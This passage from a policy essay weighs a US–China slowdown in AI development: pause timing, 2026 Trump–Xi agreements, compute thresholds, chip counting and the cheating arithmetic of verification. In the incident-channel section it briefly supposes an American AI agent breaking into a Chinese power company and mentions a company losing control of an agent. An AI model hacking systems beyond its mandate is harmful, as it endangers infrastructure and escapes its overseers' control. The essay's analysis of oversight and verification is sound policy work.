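Supporters of speed think each company should decide for itself how fast to go. But people who want a long lead mainly for safety, as Amodei does, should support a waiting period, provided some of the lead remains. Opponents of racing want a much longer wait, or a direct limit on the compute companies use for research.

People who think the two countries are linked have good reason to try a moderate slowdown without waiting for China, as *America First* suggests. They would also want to make distillation harder and closely watch how fast Chinese models improve.

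The most important unknown is how much China would slow down if America did. If Chinese labs kept up their pace after losing access to new American models, even a 90-day wait would set America back considerably relative to China. If they slowed by half, America could wait much longer without the same setback.

### A pause as an opening offer

Lifland would go further than Amodei. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

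The simple model of a leader and a follower gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead America would lose by pausing. A three-month pause would shrink a lead of 6.7 points on the capability index by 3.0 points if China copies heavily and by 3.3 if China does strong research of its own, which is nearly half the lead in either case. After returning to full speed, America would regain half of the lost ground in about seven months in the first case and 14 in the second.

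Three months is a short time for negotiations between governments that distrust each other. In mid-September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the dismissal reflected China's fear of being contained, and that its position may change if Chinese companies see catastrophic risks in their own models. Until then, Beijing might treat an American pause as a chance to catch up. A pause would be less risky if Chinese officials had privately indicated beforehand that they would respond to it.

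### What Trump and Xi agreed

Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to use their planned talks on AI to define urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss pacing.

The United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on communication in military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. None of these measures limits how fast either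 country develops AI.

An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government has to be willing to admit that one of its companies lost control of an AI agent. Australia learned about one OpenAI incident only months after it happened.

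Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

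A promise to keep humans in charge of targeting would also be very hard to check. An army can have a person approve every target on a screen, but if that person has two seconds to decide, the machine is effectively in charge. A rival would see the same missile launch whether or not the person had time to make a real decision. The promise may influence how the two armies design their weapons, but neither government can safely rely on it.

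Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the Shenzhen meeting. These disputes matter for any slowdown because chips are what Beijing most wants from Washington, and inspectors would have to count them.

### What inspectors could check

A slowdown that both countries could trust would need a limit that inspectors can measure, a list of the chips each side owns, a way to monitor their use, and an agreed response to cheating. In November 2025, MIRI proposed a strict version, a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of what the largest runs used that year. The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about five years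 to reach the training limit, so anyone below the size limit couldn't do much harm quickly.

Large training runs are the easiest to find because they need so many chips and so much electricity. The table's assumptions are that each H100 can do a quadrillion operations a second, training uses 40 percent of this capacity, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Operations in the training run | H100s needed to finish in six months | Electricity |
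|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 megawatts |

A 220-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as a small city. It would be very hard to hide because satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines. A 22-megawatt one looks like many ordinary data centers or factories, so inspectors would need to know where the chips went. A group of 160 chips fits in a few rooms. A treaty could therefore stop the next generation of giant training runs with fairly simple checks, but a limit as low as MIRI's would require tracking almost every advanced chip.

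New chips are easy to count because few factories make them, but chips already in use are harder to count. Low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to run eight secret training runs of 10^27 operations at once, although their electricity use would be harder to hide. China's government may not know where all these chips are either. Supporters of export controls and supporters of a treaty both want location checks, partly because the checks would help track chips sold from now on.

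Counting chips also doesn't show how a country uses them. A lab might claim that a large data center only serves customers when it is also training a model there. The two can be hard to tell apart because most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers to practice problems, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need either the data center's records or special equipment that can confirm what the chips computed without revealing trade secrets. Singer describes the science of verification as at an early stage, and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

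### What a country could hide

Ideas are the hardest thing to inspect. If researchers find a method that needs a third as much compute, a lab can build the same model with a third of the chips. If this happened every year, a training run that needed 160,000 H100s today would need about 6,000 in three years. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow better models every year. MIRI proposes restricting some kinds of research as well, but a few dozen people with a small number of chips could continue it in secret. A country could also steal a finished model, which fits on a few hard drives.

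Perfect verification isn't necessary, though. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month for every month it cheats, so if the other side notices after six months, the cheater has gained three. America leads by four to eight months, so it would still be ahead if China cheated. If America cheated, China would be seven to eleven months behind.

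China therefore needs inspections at least as much as the United States does. An agreement would have to let Chinese inspectors, or people China trusts, see inside American data centers, even though American officials usually talk about whether China would cheat. Embedded evaluators at American labs could be a useful start if China believed their reports.

This calculation depends on AI progress staying at roughly its present speed. If secret research with advanced AI went ten times as fast, six months of cheating could be decisive, so an agreement is easier to verify before AI can do most AI research than afterward.

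### What each view recommends on an agreement

People who want to go faster can support the incident channel and the talks on military AI, which don't slow America down. Most of them would reject a shared limit because they expect China to cheat. Those who also think AI is dangerous would have much less reason to object if inspectors could reliably find a hidden training run within a few months. Such inspections would not sway people who, like Trump, consider the danger a hoax.

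Opponents of racing want to negotiate now and to spend much more on verification whether or not the talks succeed. Their case would be weaker if Chinese leaders cared only about catching up, because verification can't make a government want an agreement.

On the entanglement view, America has more to offer. America could let Chinese companies rent chips in monitored data centers in return for limits on how they use them, and cut off access if they broke the rules. But if China is only a few years from making enough good chips of its own, this offer will soon lose its value, so America should make it early. If Huawei remains far behind, America can wait for better ways to verify what China does.
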